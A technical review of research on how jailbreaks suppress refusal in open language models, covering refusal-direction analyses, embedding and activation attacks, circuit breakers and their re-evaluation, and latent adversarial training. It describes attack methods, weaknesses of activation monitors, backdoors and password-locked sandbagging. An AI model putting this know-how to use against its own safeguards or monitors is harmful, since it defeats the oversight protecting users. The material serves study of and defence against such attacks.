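In a space with thousands of dimensions, a cosine similarity can be well above the random baseline and still be small. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in magnitude. A cosine of 0.3 would be far above that, but 91% of the shift's squared length would still lie in other directions. Averaging over prompts also tends to raise the similarity, because it cancels the parts of the shift that vary between requests.

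Some of the averages may also rest on few or unsuitable prompts. If AutoDAN succeeded against Llama-3 8B on 2.1% of the 400 requests used for this analysis, it supplied only about eight successful prompts for that model. Mistral 7B complied with 41% of harmful requests even without an attack, so it would probably have complied with some of the "successfully" jailbroken requests anyway.

The restoration test is stronger evidence. If an attack had not changed the refusal component, resetting it would have made little difference. The attacks must therefore have lowered it, at least on many of the prompts. But this does not show that lowering it was all the attacks did, or that they acted on it directly. The reset would raise even a harmless prompt's refusal component to the average for harmful prompts, and a similar increase made Gemma 7B refuse a question about yoga. Restoring the component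 might therefore be enough to cause refusal, even if the attack also worked in other ways.

It therefore matters whether the restored models still answered harmless questions, and the paper is ambiguous about this. It reports that an edit changed MMLU scores by less than one point, and changed ratings on MT-Bench, a test of open-ended conversation scored out of 10, by −0.17, −0.05 and +0.14 in the three models. The text attributes these scores to the restoration edit, but the table labels them as ablation. If the text is right, the models remained helpful with the refusal component fixed at its harmful level, and the objection about yoga is much weaker. But if the scores come from ablation, they don't show whether the restored models over-refused.

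Even on the favourable reading, the experiment is better evidence that jailbreaks share a last step than that they share a mechanism. The model might represent a rewritten request as harmless, so that nothing triggers refusal. A suffix might instead leave the representation of harm intact but stop the model from refusing. Both attacks would end with a low refusal component, and restoring it could bring refusal back in either case.

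### Three jailbreaks with different effects

*HARC* provides the most direct counter-evidence, because it measured harmfulness and refusal separately for three kinds of jailbreak. On Llama-3.1 8B, each had a different effect in the later layers:

| Jailbreak | Idea | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Give the model a persona without rules | Stays active | Suppressed |
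| PAIR | Rewrite the request | Suppressed | Stays active |
| CodeAttack | Disguise the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed |

The result for PAIR appears to contradict Yu and colleagues, who found that PAIR moves activations against the refusal direction in the closely related Llama-3 8B. It also fits poorly with the idea that an active refusal signal is enough to make a model refuse.

One possible explanation is that the usual difference-in-means direction mixes the two signals, since the harmful prompts behind it are also the ones that the model refuses. Suppose that the signals lie along perpendicular directions ĥ and f̂ and contribute equally:

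r̂ = (ĥ + f̂) / √2

An attack that lowers only harmfulness or only refusal then has a cosine of 0.71 with −r̂, and one that lowers both equally has a cosine of 1. Even an attack that lowers harmfulness by 3 and raises refusal by 1 has a cosine of 0.45. These attacks do different things, but all of them would look like ablation of the refusal direction. The risk of confusing them is greatest in the middle layers of Llama-3.1 8B, where *HARC* found that the harmfulness and refusal directions were closely aligned.

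The pattern was less distinct in Qwen2.5 7B. CodeAttack prompts again resembled harmless ones, but DAN and PAIR prompts kept moderate to high readings on both signals. The evidence therefore suggests that attacks affect the signals differently, but not that each attack has the same effect in every model. These measurements are also correlational, because *HARC* did not restore each signal separately to see which one brought refusal back.

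*HARC* also measured activations while the models generated their replies. On both models, replies to DAN and PAIR prompts had strong harmfulness readings, similar to those of other harmful replies, even when the prompt itself did not. Replies to CodeAttack prompts had weaker readings that were still distinguishable from those of harmless replies. A monitor that reads activations during the reply might therefore catch jailbreaks that a prompt-only monitor would miss. However, Bailey and colleagues (ICLR 2026) showed that attackers can find inputs that defeat activation monitors.

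### Shared components and specific ones

Ball and colleagues provide the best independent support for a shared component. For each type of jailbreak, they subtracted the average activation on plain requests from the average on the same requests with the jailbreak added. The resulting "jailbreak vectors" all had positive cosine similarities with one another, mostly between 0.4 and 0.6.

Ball and colleagues also subtracted one type's vector while the model processed jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. Most of the prompts stopped working, including those of other types. In Qwen1.5 14B, the average success rate fell from 100% to below 1% with every vector. With the least effective vector in any model, it fell to 14%. Subtracting a random vector of the same length lowered the rate only to 57–71%, and some of that drop came from garbled replies. Adding jailbreak vectors while the model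 processed plain harmful requests gave success rates of 27–93%, compared with 0–19% for a random vector.

This shared component may not be specific to breaking safety training. Every jailbreak vector compares a request with and without extra text around it, so the vectors may partly represent the presence of extra instructions. Subtracting that part would move the activation back towards that of a bare harmful request, which the model refuses. A useful control would build vectors from harmless wrappers that do not cause compliance and test whether subtracting them works equally well.

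In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods and trained probes on five models' activations to predict which attempts would succeed. On new prompts from methods used in training, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. On methods left out of training, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing. The exception was Ministral 8B, which had no explicit safety fine-tuning.

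Some of this failure may have occurred because the probes learned to recognise particular methods. Success rates differed widely between methods, so a probe could score well by identifying those that usually work, without detecting what makes them work. It would then fail on an unfamiliar method even if the underlying mechanism were the same. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that there may be universal features their probes did not capture.

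They also used the probes to steer the models. For a linear probe, they added or subtracted its weight vector. For a nonlinear probe, they adjusted each activation step by step until the probe's prediction changed. The nonlinear version generally had larger effects in both directions with a similar drop in MMLU accuracy, which they take as evidence that the relevant features are nonlinear. But the nonlinear edit might work better even if the features were linear, because it adapts to each activation while the linear edit makes the same shift everywhere.

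The two papers disagree less than they appear to, because they make different comparisons. Ball and colleagues compare prompts with and without a jailbreak, while Kirch and colleagues compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones. Many jailbreak methods could push activations in a similar direction while other, more specific effects determine whether a particular attempt works.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) found that GCG suffixes moved several safety-related features towards their opposites before the model wrote anything. In Qwen3 8B, one of the three largest changes was in a feature for fulfilling requests written in cipher, which has no obvious counterpart in a single refusal direction. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that different jailbreak prompts may involve different concepts, so it looks for a separate causal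 explanation of each.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs* (2026) compared several measures of internal change with attack success. Changes in the pathways between input and output correlated with success (r = 0.46), but suppression of safety features had no significant correlation with it (r = −0.13, p = 0.50). The paper concludes that successful attacks bypass safety features that may remain active. However, the reported p-values imply a sample of only about 30 prompt pairs, so the true correlation for suppression could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.47 to 0.24. The result therefore does not rule out a moderate role for suppression.

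Jailbreaks spread over a conversation may work differently. Husieva and Alvarez (2026), in *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, studied three automated methods that work towards a harmful answer over several messages. Harmful and harmless conversations became easier to separate in the activations as they progressed, so these attacks do not seem to depend on making harmful conversations resemble harmless ones. However, the increase in separation could also arise simply because later messages state the harmful aim more openly. Harmfulness directions estimated from different methods had low to moderate cosine similarities, and those from X-Teaming were nearly perpendicular to the rest. The study used the difference between successful and failed attacks as a proxy for refusal, so it does not directly test whether the refusal component fell.

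### Attacks that survive training against ablation

Yu and colleagues used a method called ReFAT to train models to refuse even when the refusal direction is ablated. Success rates fell for every attack on every model, but GCG still succeeded on 12–17% of requests across the three models, and AutoDAN on 28.5% for Mistral 7B. If every attack worked by ablating that one direction, the training should have protected the models against all of them. Several of the GCG suffixes that still worked made Llama-3 8B reply in Italian or in informal English. Yu and colleagues suggest that their refusal direction, estimated from ordinary instructions, did not cover these contexts well.

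These failures are weaker counter-evidence than they seem. Direct ablation also still succeeded on 10–21% of requests after the training, so the models still partly depended on the refusal direction. The jailbreak prompts that still worked might have exploited that remaining dependence. Measuring the refusal component on those prompts, and restoring it, would show whether they worked in a different way.

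### Refusal and forced answer formats

A prompt can suppress refusal without any adversarial text. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity from the WMDP benchmark. They posed each one both as an open question and as a multiple-choice question with an instruction to answer with a single letter. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice version, even when they refused the open version in most attempts.

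In Llama-3.1 8B, questions that the model usually refused had a cosine similarity with the refusal direction of 0.11–0.12 in the open-ended format and about 0.035–0.038 in the multiple-choice format. Harmless prompts averaged about 0.03. Most of the behavioural change came from the instruction to give only a letter, which lowered the probability of a typical first word of a refusal from about 50% to 5%. Describing the question as multiple-choice had much less effect.

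The refusal reading fell to nearly the harmless level, which partly fits Yu and colleagues' account. But a second process seems to be involved. When Epifantsev and colleagues disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of a refusal's first word rose from under 1% to about 5%, while disabling random heads had little effect. Those heads are in later layers than the one where the researchers measured the refusal reading, so they cannot have caused the low reading. They appear to compete with refusal nearer the output. The increase in refusal probability was small, and in Qwen3 8B both the drop in the refusal reading and the effect of disabling heads were weak or absent.

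Removing the refusal direction from Llama-3.1 8B left its answers to multiple-choice questions almost unchanged. A model could therefore keep its MMLU score while refusing the same questions in open-ended form, so multiple-choice accuracy is a poor check for over-refusal after an edit such as Yu and colleagues' restoration.

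## Stress tests that perturb embeddings and hidden states directly

Besides trying jailbreak prompts, researchers test models by changing the input embeddings or hidden activations directly. These tests measure a realistic threat to open-weight models, but for hosted models they matter mainly if the results carry over to text-based attacks.

### Searching over vectors

The gradient shows which way to move an embedding to make a chosen reply more likely, but a step in that direction almost never lands on another token's embedding. GCG therefore uses the gradient only to shortlist replacement tokens, which it then has to try out. An embedding-space attack takes the step directly and can adjust all its vectors at once. Its objective is

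min over e of L(F(x, e), y)

Here x is the embedded request, e is the attacker's set of vectors, and F gives the model's predictions. The loss L is low when the model is likely to produce y, which is usually only the opening of a reply that agrees to the request.

The vectors need not match any token. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) shifts the embeddings of the request's own tokens to make the model comply. In all four models tested, every shifted vector stayed closest to its original token. Rounding the vectors to the nearest tokens therefore returns the original request word for word, and the attack is lost.

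### How much one vector controls

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how much output an attacker can dictate this way. He chose random sequences of tokens as targets and searched for changes to the activations of the first a tokens that made the model produce each target exactly. The longest target he could force in half of the attempts grew in proportion to a:

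t_max = κa

The constant κ, called the attack multiplier, is the number of output tokens an attacker can control per attacked token. If the attacker can change only a fraction f of the coordinates, and the same change has to work on n different texts, the law becomes t_max = κfa/n.

Fort also expressed the result in bits. An activation with d coordinates of p bits each gives the attacker dp bits per token, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of size V takes log₂V bits. The number of input bits needed to control one output bit is therefore

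χ = dp / (κ log₂V)

For the smallest Pythia model, this is (512 × 16) / (24.2 × 15.6), or about 22.

| Model | Parameters | Dimensions d | Multiplier κ | Input bits per output bit χ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | 512 | 24 | 22 |
| Pythia | 410 million | 1,024 | 70 | 15 |
| Pythia | 1.4 billion | 2,048 | 128 | 16 |
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 2,560 | 105 | 25 |
| Phi-1 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 43 | 49 |
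| Phi-1.5 | 1.3 billion | 2,048 | 78 | 27 |

Fort argues that the multiplier κ grows with the width of the residual stream. Consistent with this, χ stays between 15 and 25 across the Pythia family. But width doesn't fully explain κ, because Phi-1 is as wide as the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model and its κ is only a third as large.

Replacing input tokens gives an attacker much less control than changing activations. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort needed about eight input tokens to force one output token, so an attacked activation controlled about 200 times as much output as a replaced token. A simple theory based on counting bits predicts a ratio of about 500, which is fairly close. Fort concludes that tokenisation is a powerful defence. Some systems lack this defence because they insert images or retrieved documents into the model as vectors.

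These were small models without safety training, and Fort did not limit the size of the changes. Still, the law suggests that an attacker would need to control only 16% of one token's coordinates in the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model to force a 20-token opening about half the time. An unrestricted attack on several tokens controls far more than that, so it should nearly always make a model start a harmful reply.

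### Refusals and "unlearned" knowledge

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) tested embedding-space attacks on four open models with about 7 billion parameters: Llama 2, Vicuna, Mistral and Llama Guard. They ran a separate search for each harmful request and counted the attack as successful if it worked at any point in the search. The success rate was 100% for every model, except in one setting where it was 99.4% for Vicuna. For Llama 2, the rate was 68.5% when they counted only the first reply with the desired opening.

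The search needed only nine steps on average to get an affirmative reply, which the researchers put at four orders of magnitude faster than comparable attacks on words. In Llama 2, a single set of vectors optimised on a quarter of the requests worked on up to 93.6% of the others. Fine-tuning the same model to remove its refusals reached 88.8% and used more memory. All these rates come from phrase matching, which tends to overcount successes. A toxicity classifier also found significantly more toxic replies under attack in three of the four models, but the researchers did not check whether the replies were correct.

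They then used the attack to look for knowledge of the Harry Potter books in a public version of Llama 2 that had been trained to forget them, a process called unlearning. On 55 questions about the books, the original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. Under the best embedding attack, the unlearned model produced the right answer to 30.9%.

That comparison favours the attack, because it had many chances at each question while the two models had one. Sampling the unlearned model 100 times per question, with no attack, recovered 27.8%. Most of the recovery therefore came from asking repeatedly. Some of it could also be lucky guessing, which the experiment could not rule out because it did not include a model that had never been trained on the books.

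A more basic objection is that the attacker's vectors may themselves supply the answer. *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) extracted the supposedly unlearned text from base, fine-tuned and unlearned models alike. As Fort's law would predict, a single optimised vector could even make a model output 150 random characters, which no model could have memorised.

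The objection that optimised vectors may store the answers is strongest when the search targets the answer. Schwinn and colleagues targeted only affirmative openings that did not contain the answer. Vectors they optimised on a quarter of the questions also recovered 28.6% of the answers to the rest, and those answers can't have been stored in the vectors. Testing on unseen questions is therefore a useful safeguard for this kind of audit.

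### The circuit-breaker episode

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, tried to defend models even against attackers who get past refusal. They reasoned that many different attacks lead to the same kinds of harmful output, so a defence could target the activations that produce the output and ignore how the attacker got there. Their main method, representation rerouting, fine-tunes the model with two losses:

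L = a·max(0, cos(h′, h)) + b·‖g′ − g‖

Here h and h′ are the activations of the original and retrained models on harmful text, and g and g′ are their activations on ordinary text. The first term falls to zero when h′ is perpendicular to h. The second keeps g′ close to g. Much of the harmful text consists of replies without the requests that prompted them, so the model learns to react to the reply it is writing. When it starts a harmful reply, its activations should become useless for continuing that reply, and the text should break down.

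The first results were impressive. The table gives success rates on HarmBench requests.

| Attack | Mistral 7B | With circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B | With circuit breakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
| GCG | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Steering against refusal | 73.7% | 6.2% | 91.2% | 8.7% |
| Embedding-space attack | 92.1% | 15.7% | 80.4% | 9.6% |

Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test marked out of ten, fell by less than 0.1. Zou and colleagues described the embedding-space attack as unrealistically strong, so the low figures in the last row looked like evidence of robustness to nearly worst-case attacks.

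They also tried a simpler defence that only reads the activations. A linear probe, which is a single weighted sum of the activations, scored each token of the reply, and the system replaced the reply with a refusal if any token looked harmful. With about as many false alarms as circuit breakers, the embedding-space attack succeeded 16.3% of the time on Mistral and 16.8% on Llama-3. On Mistral, the probe did almost as well as retraining the model. However, the attacker did not know about the probe and did not try to evade it.

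In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn and Geisler (2024) suspected that the success rates for embedding-space attacks were too low, because unrestricted attacks on continuous inputs normally succeed every time in other fields. They repeated the evaluation on the same two models with a few simple changes and no further tuning.

| Embedding-space attack | Mistral 7B with circuit breakers | Llama-3 8B with circuit breakers |
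|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 15.7% | 9.6% |
| Better search method and starting point | 57.2% | 51.7% |
| The same, with 20 replies per request | 100% | 100% |

The first set of changes required no extra computing, so the original attack had often failed because its search was poor. The last step also changes the definition of success to at least one harmful reply out of 20, so a 100% rate does not mean that every reply was harmful. Schwinn and Geisler checked 20 of the judge's positive verdicts by hand and found one mistake, though other replies to the same request were harmful.

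The same attack also reached 100% on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and a Mistral 7B model, none of which had circuit breakers, so at full strength the test gives defended and undefended models the same score. This result refutes the claim that circuit breakers are robust to embedding-space attacks, but does not show that they are useless against prompts. Schwinn and Geisler did not rerun GCG or the other prompt attacks, though they mention other evaluators' findings that some manually written jailbreaks worked.

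*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which studied defences for image classifiers, recommends testing every defence against an adaptive attacker and scoring each input by the most successful attack on it before averaging. If one attack succeeds on half of the requests and another succeeds on the other half, each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can try both succeeds on every request.

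Schwinn and Geisler acknowledge that embedding-space attacks are unrealistic for hosted models, whose users cannot submit vectors, but recommend these attacks as a sanity check. If a defence appears to withstand an unrestricted continuous attack, the attack was probably poor.

Limiting the attacker can make the test more informative. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2026) varied the share of each embedding that the attacker controls, from 1/32 to all of it. Their defence, which trains a model to represent malicious instructions like benign ones, blocked more attacks at full control than circuit breakers and their other baselines did at 1/32. Varying the attacker's control can therefore distinguish defences that would all fail against an unrestricted attacker. Schwinn and Geisler would want the full-control result checked with a stronger search.

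### Random noise

An attack may not need a gradient. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Robustness of Large Language Models Safety to Latent Perturbations*, added random noise to the activations at one layer of a model each time it generated a token. They tested 100 harmful requests on 12 open models, repeating the attack at every layer. A second version replaced the noise with a shift based on the gradient towards a harmful reply. The table shows results for two of the safety-trained models.

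| Model | Noise, best single layer | Noise, any layer | Gradient, best single layer | Gradient, any layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 45% | 89% | 74% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 41% | 96% | 82% | 99% |

The "any layer" figures count a request as broken if the attack works at at least one layer, so the attack gets about 30 attempts per request. With 32 independent attempts, a success rate of about 10% per attempt would be enough to reach 96%. Making the same number of attempts on the unmodified models would show how much of the "any layer" success rate is due to the noise.

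These perturbations are large, although the paper calls them small. Its formula rescales the noise to have the same mean and standard deviation as the activation it is added to. Vectors with the same number of coordinates, mean and standard deviation have the same length, so the noise is as long as the activation. The experiment therefore shows that large random shifts disrupt refusal more readily than they disrupt fluent writing. It gives little evidence about shifts of a few per cent, the size that matters for a margin certificate.

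As a remedy, Gu and colleagues fine-tuned models to give their original safe replies while noise disturbed their most fragile layers. They then blended the new weights with the old ones to limit any loss of ability. This resembles latent adversarial training, except that the perturbations are random instead of optimised. On held-out attacks, the success rate at the most vulnerable layer fell from 60% to 28% in Llama-3.2 3B and from 36% to 13% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 35% to 30% in Llama-3.1 8B. Scores on school mathematics fell by one to four points in these three models. The most vulnerable layer changed in all six retrained models, so the training partly moved the weakness elsewhere. The main test also used the same kind of random noise as the training, so it did not measure how well the models would resist the gradient version.

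In *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations*, Dubey, Chatziafratis and colleagues (2026) added noise only to the prompt's embeddings and sampled repeatedly. All six models they tested gave at least one harmful reply to each of the 100 JailbreakBench requests.

| Model | No attack | Optimised embeddings | Refusal direction removed | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 8% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
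| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 13% | 95% | 94% | 100% |
| Phi-4-mini | 16% | 75% | 96% | 100% |
| GLM-4 9B | 56% | 88% | 93% | 100% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 97% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 99% | 70% | 89% | 100% |

The last two models answered nearly everything without an attack, so only the first four are informative. On those, the noise clearly weakened refusal. The ranking of the attacks is less certain, because the noise attack used more than 20 samples on some requests while every other method got 20, though Dubey and colleagues report that extra runs did not help the other methods. The 58% for optimised embeddings on Llama-3.1 8B is also suspiciously low. If random vectors can get the model to answer every request, a good search over the same space should too, so this baseline may have the same problem as the first evaluation of circuit breakers.

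### From vectors to prompts

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's vulnerability to tampering predicts its vulnerability to prompt attacks. They define tampering as any attack that changes a model's activations or weights. They applied eight methods for unlearning hazardous biology to Llama-3 8B, producing 65 models, then ran five prompt attacks and six tampering attacks on each. They measured an attack's success by how much it raised accuracy on the biology questions of the WMDP benchmark.

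Three underlying components accounted for 89% of the variation in success across all the attacks, which suggests that many of them exploit related weaknesses. Models that were more vulnerable to embedding or activation attacks also tended to be more vulnerable to prompt attacks. The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models, so fine-tuning gave a cautious estimate of vulnerability to prompts. It also matched or beat a private attack from the UK AI Security Institute, which most of the researchers could not see, on 60 models. Adding tampering results to prompt results only modestly improved predictions of the worst prompt attack, raising the correlation from 0.77 to 0.83.

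A cautious estimate can still rank defences wrongly. Circuit-breaker training reduced accuracy on the biology questions from 70% to 26%, about the level of guessing. The best prompt attack raised it to 28% and the best tampering attack to 66%. With RMU, which pushes activations on hazardous text towards a random vector, the best prompt attack raised accuracy to 34% and the best tampering attack to 57%. RMU was more resistant to tampering than circuit-breaker training, but less resistant to prompts.

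The sample of 65 models also has limited variety, since almost all of them are checkpoints from eight training runs on one base model. When Che and colleagues repeated the experiment for refusal, with nine versions of Llama-3 8B, fine-tuning again tended to work better than the prompt attacks. They found no clear evidence that tampering and single-prompt attacks succeeded on the same models, although tampering results did correlate well with those of a private multi-turn attack. For refusal, an embedding-space score is therefore at best a rough guide to how a model will handle real prompts.

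A tampering attack can also fail to recover an ability that the model still has. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) studied models that use an ability only when the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the activations recovered 99% of the hidden ability without the password. After circuit-breaker training, the same edit recovered none of it and fine-tuning recovered at most 19%, even though the model's accuracy with the password was still close to the base model's. According to the paper, the rerouting happens again on every run and undoes any fixed edit made earlier in the network.

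Even if two models are equally vulnerable, an attack vector found on one may not work on the other. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with two networks that compute exactly the same function. The first represents an input as φ(x) and outputs w·φ(x). The second represents it as Q⁻¹φ(x), where Q is an invertible matrix, and adjusts its output weights to compensate. Any change to the input x affects both networks equally. A shift δ added to the representation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by

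w·(Qδ)

These are equal only if Q preserves the effect of δ. If Q is a random rotation in 4,096 dimensions, the best attack on the first network is on average about 1% as strong on the second, and half the time it pushes the output the wrong way.

Experiments on language models are consistent with this. Gupta and colleagues optimised embedding vectors against one model and inserted them into others with the same number of dimensions. The vectors rarely worked on independently trained models, but they worked consistently across 13 versions of one Llama 3 model with different amounts and kinds of fine-tuning. The average cosine similarity between two models' activations for the same text was above 0.9 for the fine-tuned versions and below 0.05 for the independent models. A similarity measure that ignores rotations was sometimes as high as 0.99 for independent models too, so transfer seems to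 depend on whether the models' coordinates line up. The attacks varied a lot from run to run, which the researchers acknowledge limits their conclusions.

Likewise, a refusal direction estimated on one model should be of little use on an unrelated one, though re-estimating it takes only a few hundred prompts and access to the activations. If a company fine-tunes an open model and keeps the result private, however, vectors found on the public version may still work on the private one. The attacker would need a way to insert them, such as control over a retrieval system that passes documents to the model as vectors.

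## Latent adversarial training: how it works and what it changes

Gu and colleagues trained models to keep refusing while random noise disturbed their activations, but a different layer then became the weakest. Latent adversarial training (LAT) replaces the noise with a new shift in the activations, chosen by an adversary at each training step, so nobody has to write or optimise jailbreak prompts.

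### One training step

Split the model into two parts. The early part f turns a prompt x into activations f(x), and the later part g turns those activations into a reply, so the whole model is g(f(x)). The training data pair each harmful request x with a refusal y and a harmful reply ỹ. One step then goes as follows:

1. Run the early layers to get f(x).
2. With the weights fixed, search for a shift δ, no longer than a limit ε, that makes the harmful reply likely and the refusal unlikely. The adversary minimises −log P(ỹ | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(y | f(x) + δ)).
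3. With δ fixed, update the weights to lower the same loss with the two replies exchanged: −log P(y | f(x) + δ) − log(1 − P(ỹ | f(x) + δ)).
4. In the same update, add a second loss on harmless prompts, without any shift, that penalises changes to the model's ordinary answers.

The next training step searches again for a perturbation δ, this time against the updated weights. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo et al., 2024) uses these losses against jailbreaks. Its adversary moves δ along the gradient and scales it back to length ε whenever it exceeds that length. The adversary shifts only the activations of the prompt's tokens, because its loss and the model's loss target different replies.

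The loss on harmless prompts had two versions. One trains the model on ready-made helpful answers. The other penalises the KL divergence from the original model, a measure of how far the next-token probabilities have moved. The KL version generally worked better, perhaps because ready-made answers can be worse than the ones the model already gives.

Suppose, as a toy example, that the later layers refuse whenever the reading r̂ᵀh exceeds 1.5, and a harmful prompt has a reading of 1.8. An adversary with ε = 1 subtracts r̂, which lowers the reading to 0.8, and the model complies. The update can fix this by raising the prompt's reading above 2.5, by lowering the threshold, or by making the later layers also respond to some other sign of harm. All three changes lower the loss, and the objective does not favour the last one.

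### Targets and depths

Earlier versions of LAT were untargeted. The adversary only tried to make the refusal unlikely:

max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y)

In untargeted LAT, the adversary can succeed by turning the reply into nonsense, which is no use to a real attacker. Targeted LAT gives the adversary a harmful reply to aim for, so training concentrates on shifts that make the model comply. When Sheshadri and colleagues compared the two on Llama-3 8B, untargeted LAT reduced general performance less. It defended about as well or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against GCG and prefilling, in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's reply.

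The other choice is where to apply the shift. If f only looks up the tokens' embeddings, the method is embedding-level adversarial training, also called continuous adversarial training. If f includes some of the model's layers, the shift acts on hidden activations and can produce states that no small change to the embeddings would produce. Sheshadri and colleagues found that shifting activations at several depths at once, with a separate limit on each shift, usually worked better than shifting them at one.

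Embedding-level training can reduce a model's general ability. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, applied it to six models. On Mistral 7B, it cut GCG's success rate from 74.6% to 7.4%, but the preference rate, the share of replies that a judge model preferred to those of a fixed reference model, fell from 91.0% to 15.8%. Qwen2.5 7B's preference rate fell less, from 91.1% to 77.1%, while GCG's success rate fell from 71.2% to 20.6%. Fu and Wang then added a penalty for embedding tables that stretch some directions more than others. This raised Vicuna's preference rate from 36.7% to 65.1%, with slightly weaker robustness, but lowered Llama-3.1 8B's from 45.7% to 29.7%.

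LAT-ReFT, a variant of LAT that takes less compute, trains small edits to the activations instead of all the weights. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tests it on language models used as classifiers, so its effect on written replies is unknown.

### Six attacks on two Llama models

Sheshadri and colleagues reported the first results for targeted LAT against jailbreaks. They combined ordinary refusal training with embedding-level and hidden-layer attacks. The table gives their results for Llama-3 8B, scored by a judge model with the StrongREJECT rubric. AutoPrompt is an older gradient-based search for adversarial words, and the many-shot attack fills the prompt with examples of compliance.

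| Test | Original model | Refusal training | With embedding and latent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct request | 8.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PAIR | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Prefilling | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| AutoPrompt | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| GCG | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many-shot with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| MMLU accuracy | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Harmless requests answered | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

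The full method was the best or tied for best defence against every attack, but it lowered the MMLU score by 2.5 points. Refusal training alone accounted for 35 of the 42 points by which it reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks. LAT helped most clearly against PAIR, where refusal training alone made the model more vulnerable. The Llama-3 comparison did not include a model trained with only embedding-level attacks, so we can't tell how much of the improvement beyond refusal training came from attacking the hidden layers.

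The Llama-2 7B experiments do include that comparison. Embedding-level training had already reduced the success rate of prefilling attacks from 27.7% to 4.3% and of GCG from 16.8% to 1.9%, which left little room for improvement. Adding hidden-layer attacks gave the best average robustness but lowered the model's rating for open-ended conversation from 0.622 to 0.586 on a scale from 0 to 1. The original model scored 0.633.

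The savings in computing are much clearer. R2D2, a defence that trains against GCG's adversarial strings, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the model as plain refusal training. The combined method with LAT needed only 9 times as many, and matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure. It used about 1/36 as many GPU hours as R2D2, a smaller saving than in the number of passes.

Sheshadri and colleagues read replies by hand and estimated that, for some attacks, most of the "successes" were false positives, so the true rates may be lower than these figures. A second judge, from HarmBench, gave higher rates but a similar ranking. Their manual tests also showed that a harmful request framed as a history question could still get past the Llama-3 model.

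LAT also helped remove backdoors, which are secret phrases that switch a model to harmful behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues took five models with backdoors and trained them to prefer harmless replies, without using the phrases. After ordinary preference training, the triggered replies were still harmful in most cases. Adding LAT greatly improved them in all five models, usually lowering MMLU scores by a point or less. Finding the secret phrase could be impossible, but the adversary doesn't need it if it can find an activation shift with a similar effect.

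The other was unlearning. After a model was trained to remove hazardous knowledge, an attacker could recover much of it by fine-tuning repeatedly on two examples. This closed 74.7% of the gap between the unlearned model and the original without LAT, and 59.9% with it. LAT slowed the recovery, but the attack needed so little data that the difference offers little protection.

### The distribution gap

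A model can withstand a carefully optimised string and then answer the same request in the past tense or in another language. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, trace this to the prompts that adversarial training starts from. The aim is a low robust loss over all the prompts that people might write:

R_pop = E over (x, y) from q of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

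Here q is the distribution of real language. Training replaces q with a fixed list of examples, so it protects a neighbourhood around each listed prompt, and a translated request may lie outside all of them. A stronger search for δ does not help, because it still searches the same neighbourhoods.

Covering q better requires more varied prompts that would naturally lead to harmful replies. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it is good at producing a reply to a given prompt but awkward to use for finding prompts that fit a given reply. A diffusion language model can fill in missing text anywhere in a passage. In distributional adversarial training (DAT), Hu and colleagues fix a harmful reply, have a diffusion model fill in prompts that could have preceded it, and keep the prompts that work best against the model they are defending. They then run embedding-level adversarial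 training on those prompts.

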